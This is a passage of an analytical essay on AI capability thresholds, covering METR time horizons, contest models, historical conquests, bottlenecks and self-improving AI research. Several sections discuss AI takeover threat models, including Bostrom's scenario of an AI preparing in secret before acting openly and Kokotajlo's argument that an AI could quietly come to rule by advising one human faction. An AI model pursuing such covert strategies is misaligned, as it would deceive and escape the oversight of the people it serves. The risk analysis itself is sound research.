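This works only if mistakes are visible and reversible. An agent can rewrite a faulty program, but it can't recall a payment sent to the wrong person. METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish mistakes, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. Its tasks also have clear criteria for success, which makes mistakes easier to notice. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November 2026 tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model may not notice that an evaluation it wrote is useless, because there is no clear signal like a program crashing.

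Trying again is also useless if the agent makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of steps, and would fail on a fifth of those however many times it tried. Even if it notices every mistake, it will still fail on 0.2% of steps, and so have only about a 50% chance of completing a 350-step plan.

AI agents tend to get the same result each time they attempt a given task. METR runs each task about six times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Zhao reports from their work that an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so retries could not have raised its success rate near that horizon above about two-thirds unless further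 attempts solved some of the tasks it had always failed.

An agent that gets only one attempt can still finish more plans if its errors are concentrated in some of them. If every step has a 1% chance of error, the agent finishes 37% of 100-step plans. If the error rate is instead 0.1% per step in half of the plans and 1.9% in the other half, the average is still 1%, but the agent finishes 53%, because more of the errors fall on plans that would have failed anyway. Assuming that errors are independent therefore underestimates the success rate of a single attempt, though it overestimates how much retries help.

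### METR's time horizons since 2025

METR's published time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 50% of the time, have grown roughly 40-fold since early 2025. The table lists these horizons, with 95% confidence intervals for the two Claude Opus models.

| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 59 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
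| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its tasks twice during this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored about three hours on the larger set METR adopted in early 2026. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model, comes from press coverage of that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),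 which also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

If the failure rate were constant, as in Ord's model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had a 98.8% chance of getting through each minute of work, as timed for a human, and GPT-6 Astra a 99.97% chance. The difference is little more than one percentage point, but it cuts the failure rate 40-fold. AI companies needed about a year and a half of exceptionally fast progress to achieve it, so the gain was not small judged by the time it took.

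The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known, although it is estimated from a few attempts or sometimes guessed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But an error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings also represent a larger advance than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

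The estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because METR had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks even in the larger set of early 2026, so METR had little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. Beyond the range that the tasks cover, the estimate depends mainly on the shape of the curve that METR assumes.

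Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims about rapid AI progress, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that a 50% success rate shows nothing about reliability. He pointed out that models still had plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95% success. The required success rate makes a large difference. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.7-fold, from 15 to 25 minutes. Two models are too few to show that the gap between the horizons is widening, and METR finds that both grow at about the same rate over the whole series of models. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could determine the result.

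Horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's agents still failed on slightly more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, though their success rate had doubled since March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that projections from METR's data greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those projections predict. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, and OpenAI's success rates are its own estimates, so part of the difference may come from the methods. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that the last row of the table applies to a week of any work an employer might assign.

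### Where planning ahead pays

An agent that can complete longer plans gains power only in surroundings where longer plans work better. Ugurcan Mugan and Malcolm MacIver studied this in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators in complex naturalistic environments* (2020) by simulating an animal trying to reach safety while a predator hunted it. In some runs the animal imagined possible sequences of moves and chose the best, and in others it followed habits. The researchers varied how far the animal could see and how much cover there was.

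Planning helped little under conditions like those in water, where an animal can't see far and usually notices a predator only when it is close. On land, where animals see much further, the benefit depended on the terrain. Planning helped most in a landscape like a savanna, with clumps of cover separated by open ground, where the animal could watch the predator and choose a route out of its sight. In very open or very dense terrain, habits worked nearly as well as planning.

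Mugan and MacIver suggest that moving onto land gave vertebrates a reason to evolve planning. If so, planning became valuable because of a change in what animals could see, and a slightly better brain would have helped a fish little. The simulations can't show that this happened, but they do show that the same gain in planning can be nearly worthless in one place and decide whether an animal survives in another. They also included an opponent that reacted to the animal's moves, whereas none of the tasks in METR's original paper involved other agents. The paper's time horizons therefore don't show how long a plan an AI could carry out while someone was trying to stop it.

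## How large an advantage does an agent need to change the course of events?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished power over nature, which depends on how able an agent is, from power over other agents, which depends on how its ability compares with theirs. A castaway who wants to leave an island only has to build a boat that floats, however good other people's boats are, but a crew that wants to win a race has to be faster than the other crews.

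### An agent without rivals

Bostrom proposed a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" for power over nature. A singleton is a decision-maker with no opponents and no internal conflicts. It is wise if it is patient and careful to avoid catastrophes that would permanently end its plans. A set of abilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could eventually take over and reshape much of the reachable universe.

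According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thinks this threshold is low and that human intelligence already exceeds it. A singleton no more intelligent than humans would have no wars to fight and could spend a million years learning to build spaceships. It could also start with only a few strong skills, because some skills can be used to acquire others. For example, an AI that was good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked. Above the threshold, extra ability would mostly help the singleton reach the same result sooner.

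Nobody can test this claim, and we can infer little from it about an agent that has rivals. Humanity as a whole may be above the threshold, but no country can reshape the Earth as it likes, because other countries would resist. Neanderthals may have been above it too, but they died out after our species arrived. Patience is also much less useful to an agent whose rivals can act first.

Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of a world where it has rivals: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He calls an ability a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that could out-hack any single person might still fall short, since thousands of defenders can share what they find. In his takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret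 and acts openly only when it is almost certain to win.

Power over nature can also give an agent power over other agents. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country with a temporary lead in technology could claim unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system, perhaps gaining a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

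### What a 10% advantage is worth

Economists who study lobbying, lawsuits and wars often use a formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If two sides have strengths *a* and *b*, the first side wins with probability

*a*^*m* / (*a*^*m* + *b*^*m*).

The odds that a side with strength *a* beats a side with strength *b* are (*a*/*b*)^*m*, where *m* measures how decisive the contest is. When *m* is 0, the result is a coin toss whatever the strengths, and when *m* is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. With a 10% advantage and *m* = 10, the odds are 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1, which is a 72% chance of winning.

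| Advantage in strength | Chance of winning at *m* = 1 | At *m* = 10 | At *m* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 52% | 62% |
| 10% | 52% | 72% | 99% |
| 100% | 67% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

To have a 90% chance of winning, or odds of 9 to 1, an agent must be nine times as strong as its opponent at *m* = 1, but only 25% stronger at *m* = 10 and 4.5% stronger at *m* = 50. This is the logistic curve again, with the logarithm of *a* as ability, the logarithm of *b* as difficulty and *m* as steepness. But here the difficulty depends on another agent's strength, which may also be increasing.

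Repetition can make a small edge decisive even when each round is mostly luck. Suppose that two sides have 20 units each, the loser of every round hands one unit to the winner, and they continue until one side has nothing left. A side that wins each round with probability *p* and loses with probability *q* = 1 − *p* takes everything with probability

1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)²⁰).

With a 10% advantage at *m* = 1, the stronger side's chance of winning each round, *p*, is 52.4%, and *q*/*p* is 1/1.1, so it wins the whole struggle about 87% of the time. The struggle lasts 311 rounds on average. If the two sides had staked all their units on a single round, the stronger one would have won only 52% of the time.

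The same game has a threshold when one side starts far behind. The next table shows the chances of a side with 20 units against an opponent with 180.

| Chance of winning each round | Chance of taking everything |
|---|---|
| 47.6% | about 1 in 33 million |
| 50% | 10% |
| 52.4% | 85% |

If the opponent had a million units, the last figure would still be 85%. An agent with an edge has to survive the early rounds, when a run of bad luck can ruin it, but after that the size of its opponent hardly affects the outcome, although a larger opponent takes longer to beat. When the smaller side takes all 200 units, it needs about 3,600 rounds on average, and a real opponent would use that time to find out why it was losing.

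### Why some contests are more decisive than others

A modest difference in skill affects the result much more in a game of chess than in a hand of poker. A poker hand depends largely on the cards, so a much better player often loses it. Chess has no random element, and a game lasts for dozens of moves, each of which gives the weaker player another opportunity to make a mistake.

An advantage matters less if the weaker side can copy the stronger side's methods, or if onlookers join forces against the stronger side. It also matters less if both sides can do each other unacceptable harm. For example, a country with 10% more nuclear missiles than its enemy gains almost nothing from the extra ones. Nobody has measured *m* for a struggle between AI systems and people, and without it we can't say how large an advantage an AI would need.

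Numbers can also outweigh quality. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of modern battle in which every soldier can fire at every enemy. In this model, an army's strength is the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number, so a force facing ten times as many enemies needs soldiers who are a hundred times as effective. If soldiers can fight only one against one, as on a narrow bridge, ten times as effective is enough. The side with 20 units in the game above never has to face all 180 at once, and every unit it wins joins its side. A small army needs similar advantages to conquer a large country.

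### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small armies have sometimes changed the course of events. He was responding to the view that an AI would start with so few resources that it would need godlike technology to take over the world. His examples are three early sixteenth-century commanders from Spain and Portugal.

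| Commander | His own force | What he took | Local help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | about 500 men at first, 1,000 at the final siege | the Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the final siege |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | the larger Inca Empire | some Inca generals and a puppet emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 soldiers | strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | local allies in battles and garrisons |

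The invaders had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the result. He thinks 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He suggests that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had more practice dealing with unfamiliar peoples. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for decades, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done. The Incas had no such experience, and their emperor agreed to a meeting at which Pizarro took him hostage.

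In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process that starts small. Winning a battle brings a commander allies, who help him win the next one. Native allies eventually made up about 98% of Cortés's army. In the discussion of the talk, one participant proposed that once an advantage crosses some threshold, the extent of a conquest depends more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of the advantage. The game with 200 units behaves this way. Another participant observed that real empires stopped growing. Before modern times they seldom held more than about 60 million people, and the Mongol Empire, which reached about 110 million, soon split in a war of succession. The advantage that wins early battles evidently shrinks as an empire grows.

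Kokotajlo infers that an AI might only need to be somewhat better than its opponents at skills such as cyberwarfare, propaganda and analysing military intelligence. One faction of people could follow the AI's advice, defeat the others and then find that the AI was effectively in charge, so the AI might never fight humans as a group.

### Disease and allies

The most common objection is that disease explains most of the Spanish success. Matthew Barnett argued this in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, pointing to smallpox and other European diseases to which people in the Americas had no immunity. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war that followed was barely over when Pizarro took the new emperor hostage. Smallpox also spread through the Aztec capital before the final siege. Africans did have immunity to these diseases, and Europeans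 did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century.

Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this after reading three long histories of the period. Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, and in Mexico it killed people on both sides. But Afonso also gained the least of the conquerors, since he took harbours and left the great Asian empires in place.

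Many historians put more weight on local allies. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the Spaniards could not have defeated the Aztecs without native help, above all from Tlaxcala. This small state, which had resisted the empire for decades, first fought Cortés and then joined him, providing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, refuge and knowledge of Aztec tactics. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall reports that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. According to ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to disease, rivalries among local states and Spanish steel.

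If two alliances are almost evenly matched, a small addition to one of them can decide the war. This helps explain why the Aztec capital fell, but not why Spain ended up ruling Mexico. Carballo's explanation is that Spain's allies expected it to act like the victorious cities they knew, which collected tribute and let their subjects run their own affairs. Spain instead imposed direct rule, although Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century.

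Historians disagree about how much the invaders' weapons mattered. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) describe the "military revolution" thesis, that Europeans expanded because a military and naval advantage made it possible and profitable. The political scientist J. C. Sharman rejects this thesis in *Myths of military revolution*. He argues that Europe's overseas expeditions lacked the armies and tactics that had transformed war within Europe. In his view, Europeans succeeded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and especially by deferring to non-Western states that were too strong to fight. A review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books describes cases where Europeans relied on force and failed. Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge numbers of men and sums of money to North Africa but gained little, and in 1698 the Omanis captured Mombasa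 from the Portuguese despite its European-style fortifications.

Failures like these matter because Kokotajlo chose famous successes as his examples. In his favour, he predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third example, and then found Afonso, whom he had not heard of. When someone asked him about conquistadors who failed, he recalled perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He knew of no other American empire as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas that had survived an attempted conquest.

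The Spanish conquests are good evidence that a few hundred people can come to rule millions without starting with more power than everyone else combined. They are weaker evidence that a small advantage is enough, because the Spaniards had steel, horses, ocean-going ships, experience and partial immunity to smallpox, and nobody can work out how they would have done with only one of these.

### How vulnerable is the world?

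Smallpox has no intelligence, but it changed the course of the war in Mexico because the people it infected had no immunity. Kaj Sotala made a more general version of this point about AI in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). Bostrom had written about a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. Sotala added the concept of a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a global catastrophe, with something like ten million deaths.

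An AI could have a major strategic advantage without a decisive one, since wrecking a society usually takes less ability than ruling it. Sotala argued that the ability needed for either depends on how vulnerable the world is. An AI that can only break into computers could do far more damage in a country that has connected its power stations and hospitals to the internet than in one that runs them by hand. Better vaccines, software repairs and backup systems raise the level of ability an attacker needs.

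Suppose that an attacker and a defender are evenly matched and *m* is 10 in the contest formula. If the attacker becomes 10% stronger, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 72%. If the defender becomes 10% weaker instead, the attacker's chance rises to 74%, even though the attacker's ability has not changed. This kind of capability threshold therefore depends on the defender as well as the AI. An AI system could cross it without improving if the world came to depend on something that the system could already attack.

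Testing an AI in isolation can't fully measure its power to change events. A test can show that a model can break into a certain kind of network, but its power also depends on how many such networks exist, what they control and how quickly their owners respond.

### Do small differences among gifted people matter?

The online essay *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that Albert Einstein was only a little better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet achieved far more. In 1905 alone, he explained the photoelectric effect and the random motion of particles in a liquid, and introduced special relativity. The essay concludes that small gains in intelligence near Einstein's level can greatly increase what someone can do, and that AI may improve abruptly when it reaches that level.

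A commenter replied that this may reflect Einstein's position relative to other physicists. Whoever is slightly ahead of everyone else makes the discoveries that are just within reach before anyone else can. The rewards can be far out of proportion to the lead. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted designs for a telephone to the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Bell became famous, but the world would have had telephones without him.

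The largest body of evidence on very gifted people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which since the 1970s has followed Americans who did exceptionally well on a university entrance test by age 13. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% of ability into quarters by score. Over 25 years later, the highest quarter were more likely than the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5%. In earlier figures from the project, 13.2% of the highest quarter of the top 1% held a patent, compared with 4.8% of the lowest quarter. About 1% of the general population holds one.

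These results indicate that extra intelligence still matters above an IQ of about 120, contrary to a popular belief. They do not show that small differences have vast effects. The top 1% begins at an IQ of about 135 and has no upper limit, and Lubinski and Benbow point out that it contains more than a third of the range of human ability. Its highest and lowest quarters are therefore far apart in ability, yet their patent rates differ by a factor of less than three.

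Success doesn't increase in proportion to the rarity of ability either. In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014), 4.1% of people who had been in the top 1% in mathematics had tenure at a major research university four decades later. Lubinski and Benbow also report rates of 7.5% and 4.3% for two groups who had been in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal ability. These groups were a hundred times more selective, but their rates were less than twice as high. However, researchers had followed them for a shorter time, so some members may have got tenure later.

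The study can't fully separate ability from opportunity. Stewart-Williams defends its conclusions in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, but a reader's comment on his post relays the writer Erik Hoel's objection that 95% of participants in one part of the study had taken some form of accelerated schooling. Researchers were therefore not simply observing what talented children would do on their own. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the differences remain after accounting for participants' level of education and the quality of their universities.

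In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) looked for thresholds across the whole population. They compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life, using four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. Most outcomes either improved in a roughly straight line with ability or hardly depended on it. On average, ability explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences between people, depending on the type of outcome. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only another 0.1%. They found no point at which ability stopped helping, and no general sign of a point at which it started to help much more.

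Other research mostly agrees. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship* cites a review in which only 5–6% of studies of ability and job performance found a curved relationship. The top of the income scale may be an exception, but in the opposite direction from what the Einstein argument predicts. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found in Swedish data that average cognitive ability stops rising among the highest earners. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* uses a simulation to show how this can happen if each success makes the next one more likely. Moderately skilled people who get lucky early then overtake many who are more skilled, so the most successful people are not the most able on average.

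None of these studies can rule out a steep rise at Einstein's level, because a random sample of 48,558 people would include only about five from the top 1 in 10,000. Broad measures such as income and education would also miss most of what made Einstein unusual, since education data would record the founder of a new branch of physics only as someone with a doctorate. The claim about small gains near his level therefore depends on a few famous people who were already known to be extraordinary before anyone asked how much cleverer they were.

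## When do bottlenecks absorb a gain, and when does a gain feed on itself?

An agent can become much better at one part of a job without getting the job done much sooner. If a bakery buys an oven that bakes a loaf in a minute, but its only van still takes all morning to deliver the bread, customers wait almost as long as before. The van is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole result however much the other steps improve. Many economists expect bottlenecks to absorb most of what AI could otherwise achieve. The main reply is that AI can speed up the research that improves AI, so one gain helps produce the next.

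### Why better AI may change the world slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make the broadest case that AI's effects will be gradual. They call even electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they accept that AI could transform society, but not that it will do so suddenly. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms' adoption of the tool is diffusion.

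A more capable model directly speeds up only the first of these. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and notes that testing a model doesn't tell us whether products built on it are useful. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in the subtitle of a May 2025 essay that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

The argument for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* is strongest where many people have to change their habits before a technology has any effect. It is weaker where the developer is also the user, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. Slow diffusion also gives little protection against someone who uses AI to attack others, because the victims don't have to adopt AI for the attack to work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay,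 accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

Another argument for gradual effects is that people fill the gaps in what AI can do. Suppose science consists of 100 kinds of task. When AI can do five of them, people do the other 95, and when it can do 15, people do the other 85. Science speeds up because AI works faster than people, but AI doesn't take over abruptly. On this view, a single weakness such as poor long-term memory doesn't hold everything back, because a person can remember what the AI forgets. Fixing the weakness therefore helps less than it would if the AI had been working alone.

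Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how AI took on more of the company's coding. From 2023 to 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots. Coding agents then began to write and edit code by themselves, sometimes whole files at a time.

### Weak links

Economists describe a task that limits the whole process as a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that every task is essential and that a surplus of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. In a simple case with two tasks, total output Y depends on their separate outputs as follows:

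1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂.

If each task has an output of 10, Y is 5. Raising the first task's output to 100 raises Y to 9.1, and raising it to 1,000 raises Y to 9.9. Even unlimited output from the first task can't raise Y above 10, the output of the second.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0.5 in this example, and lower values mean tighter bottlenecks. Suppose that AI contributes a share *s* of the value of some work, and that its contribution becomes unlimited while people's contribution stays the same. If σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

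(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

| Elasticity (σ) | Gain if AI's share is 50% | If it is 90% | If it is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Forecasts therefore depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2023 model by takeoff researcher Tom Davidson that uses a value equivalent to 0.67. The model predicted that AI would take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. That change would be very fast, though without a sudden jump.

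Jones and Tonetti expect weak links to matter more. They studied the American economy since 1950 and concluded that most productivity growth came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In their simulations of the future, which build on these patterns, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

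These figures are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. But some critics accept much of the reasoning and dispute the dates. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the economists' fastest scenario, because its author expects automation sooner.

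Weak links also limit harm less than they limit rapid growth. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system would not need AI to be good at anything else.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI has become very good at writing code and companies keep detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of the developers' activity and AI use to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers.

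Demirer and colleagues measured activity in commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, the developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

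They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. At that value, unlimited AI work would only about double output, even if AI already contributed 90% of the value. Part of the gap between commits and releases may reflect how work is measured, since AI agents may save their work more often than people do. The lack of growth in usage may also have little to do with programming, because people have limited time to spend on apps.

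In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that wanted to remove such bottlenecks. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. Productivity meant the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague normally checks before it becomes part of the product. The company paid for commercial AI tools and did not limit their use. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

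The company reached its target in the tenth month, though the announcement made little difference. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, doubling after about nine months of use. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. The new pull requests were also larger than before, so people had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The gains were mostly in newer parts of the codebase, with almost none in the oldest.

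The main bottleneck was code review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, so the company relied more on automated review. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The company did not have to undo a larger share of changes or make more fixes later. A bottleneck can therefore ease when people reorganise their work around it, although this took most of a year at a company that was trying hard.

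Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so He and colleagues can't give the exact size of the effect. They compared each developer with their own earlier record, which removes permanent differences between people but not every other cause. They also regard the company as unusually favourable to AI, so its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### Beginners in a laboratory

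Physical work may have tighter bottlenecks than software. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the leading language models.

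Such models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests. But only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped people grow cells, since 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

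The people with AI did get further. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This kind of improvement barely changes how many people finish until it gets them past the last obstacle. The models also made mistakes, often suggesting the wrong materials, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence that a model can score high on tests without giving a beginner practical ability. But it used models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, and so few people finished that it couldn't have detected a modest effect on completion. The trial therefore doesn't show how much a current model would help.

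### The last few tasks matter most

The arithmetic of bottlenecks contains a threshold of its own. Suppose that a job takes 100 hours and AI makes a share *f* of it instantaneous. The rest still takes 100 × (1 − *f*) hours, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − *f*).

The total number of neutrons in a uranium pile follows the same formula, with *k* in place of *f*. If AI does its share ten times faster than people instead of instantly, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/10).

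| Share of the work that AI does | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | no limit | 10 times |

If AI does its share of a job instantly, automating the first half makes the job twice as fast, and going from 90% to 99% makes it another ten times faster. The people who fill the gaps keep progress smooth at first, but towards the end they are the bottleneck, and removing the last of them has the largest effect. The company that doubled its pull requests had the speed-up that comes from making half the work instantaneous, so its experience is a poor guide to what would happen at 95% automation.

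A small gain in ability will have this effect only if it lets AI take over many of the remaining tasks at once. That could happen if they all depend on the same skill, such as judging which experiments are worth running. If they require different things, such as good judgement, manual dexterity and regulatory approval, AI will probably take them over one at a time, if at all. Some delays, such as the days a cell culture takes to grow, don't depend on the ability of the person or machine doing the work.

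### When AI improves AI

AI research differs from baking bread or writing apps because its product can do more of the same research. Whether this leads to ever faster progress depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

Let S stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R stand for research effort. A standard economic model has software improve at the rate

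dS/dt = S^(1 − *b*) × R^*c*.

The number *b* measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better, and *c* measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort. Dividing by S gives the proportional growth rate, R^*c*/S^*b*. If *b* is above zero and a fixed number of human researchers do all the work, this rate falls as software improves.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to

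S^(*c* − *b*).

If *c* is greater than *b*, growth speeds up as software improves. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if *c* is smaller, growth slows down. Each doubling of S takes 2^(*b* − *c*) times as long as the one before, so when *b* is 1 and *c* is 1.2, it takes 87% as long. The next table keeps *b* at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *c* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
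|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | 20 years |
| 0.95 | 104% | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years |
| 1.05 | 97% | 8.6 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 5.8 years |

If the doublings kept getting shorter at the rate in the last row, infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. In practice, something would run out first. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. He overlooked the case where *c* is less than *b*, in which progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

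Crossing this threshold is hard to notice, since progress at *c* = 0.95 and *c* = 1.05 looks almost the same for years. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a reproduction number as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Gains build on themselves when this number is above 1. Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has crossed the threshold. A company that spends enough can progress rapidly even when the number is below 1.

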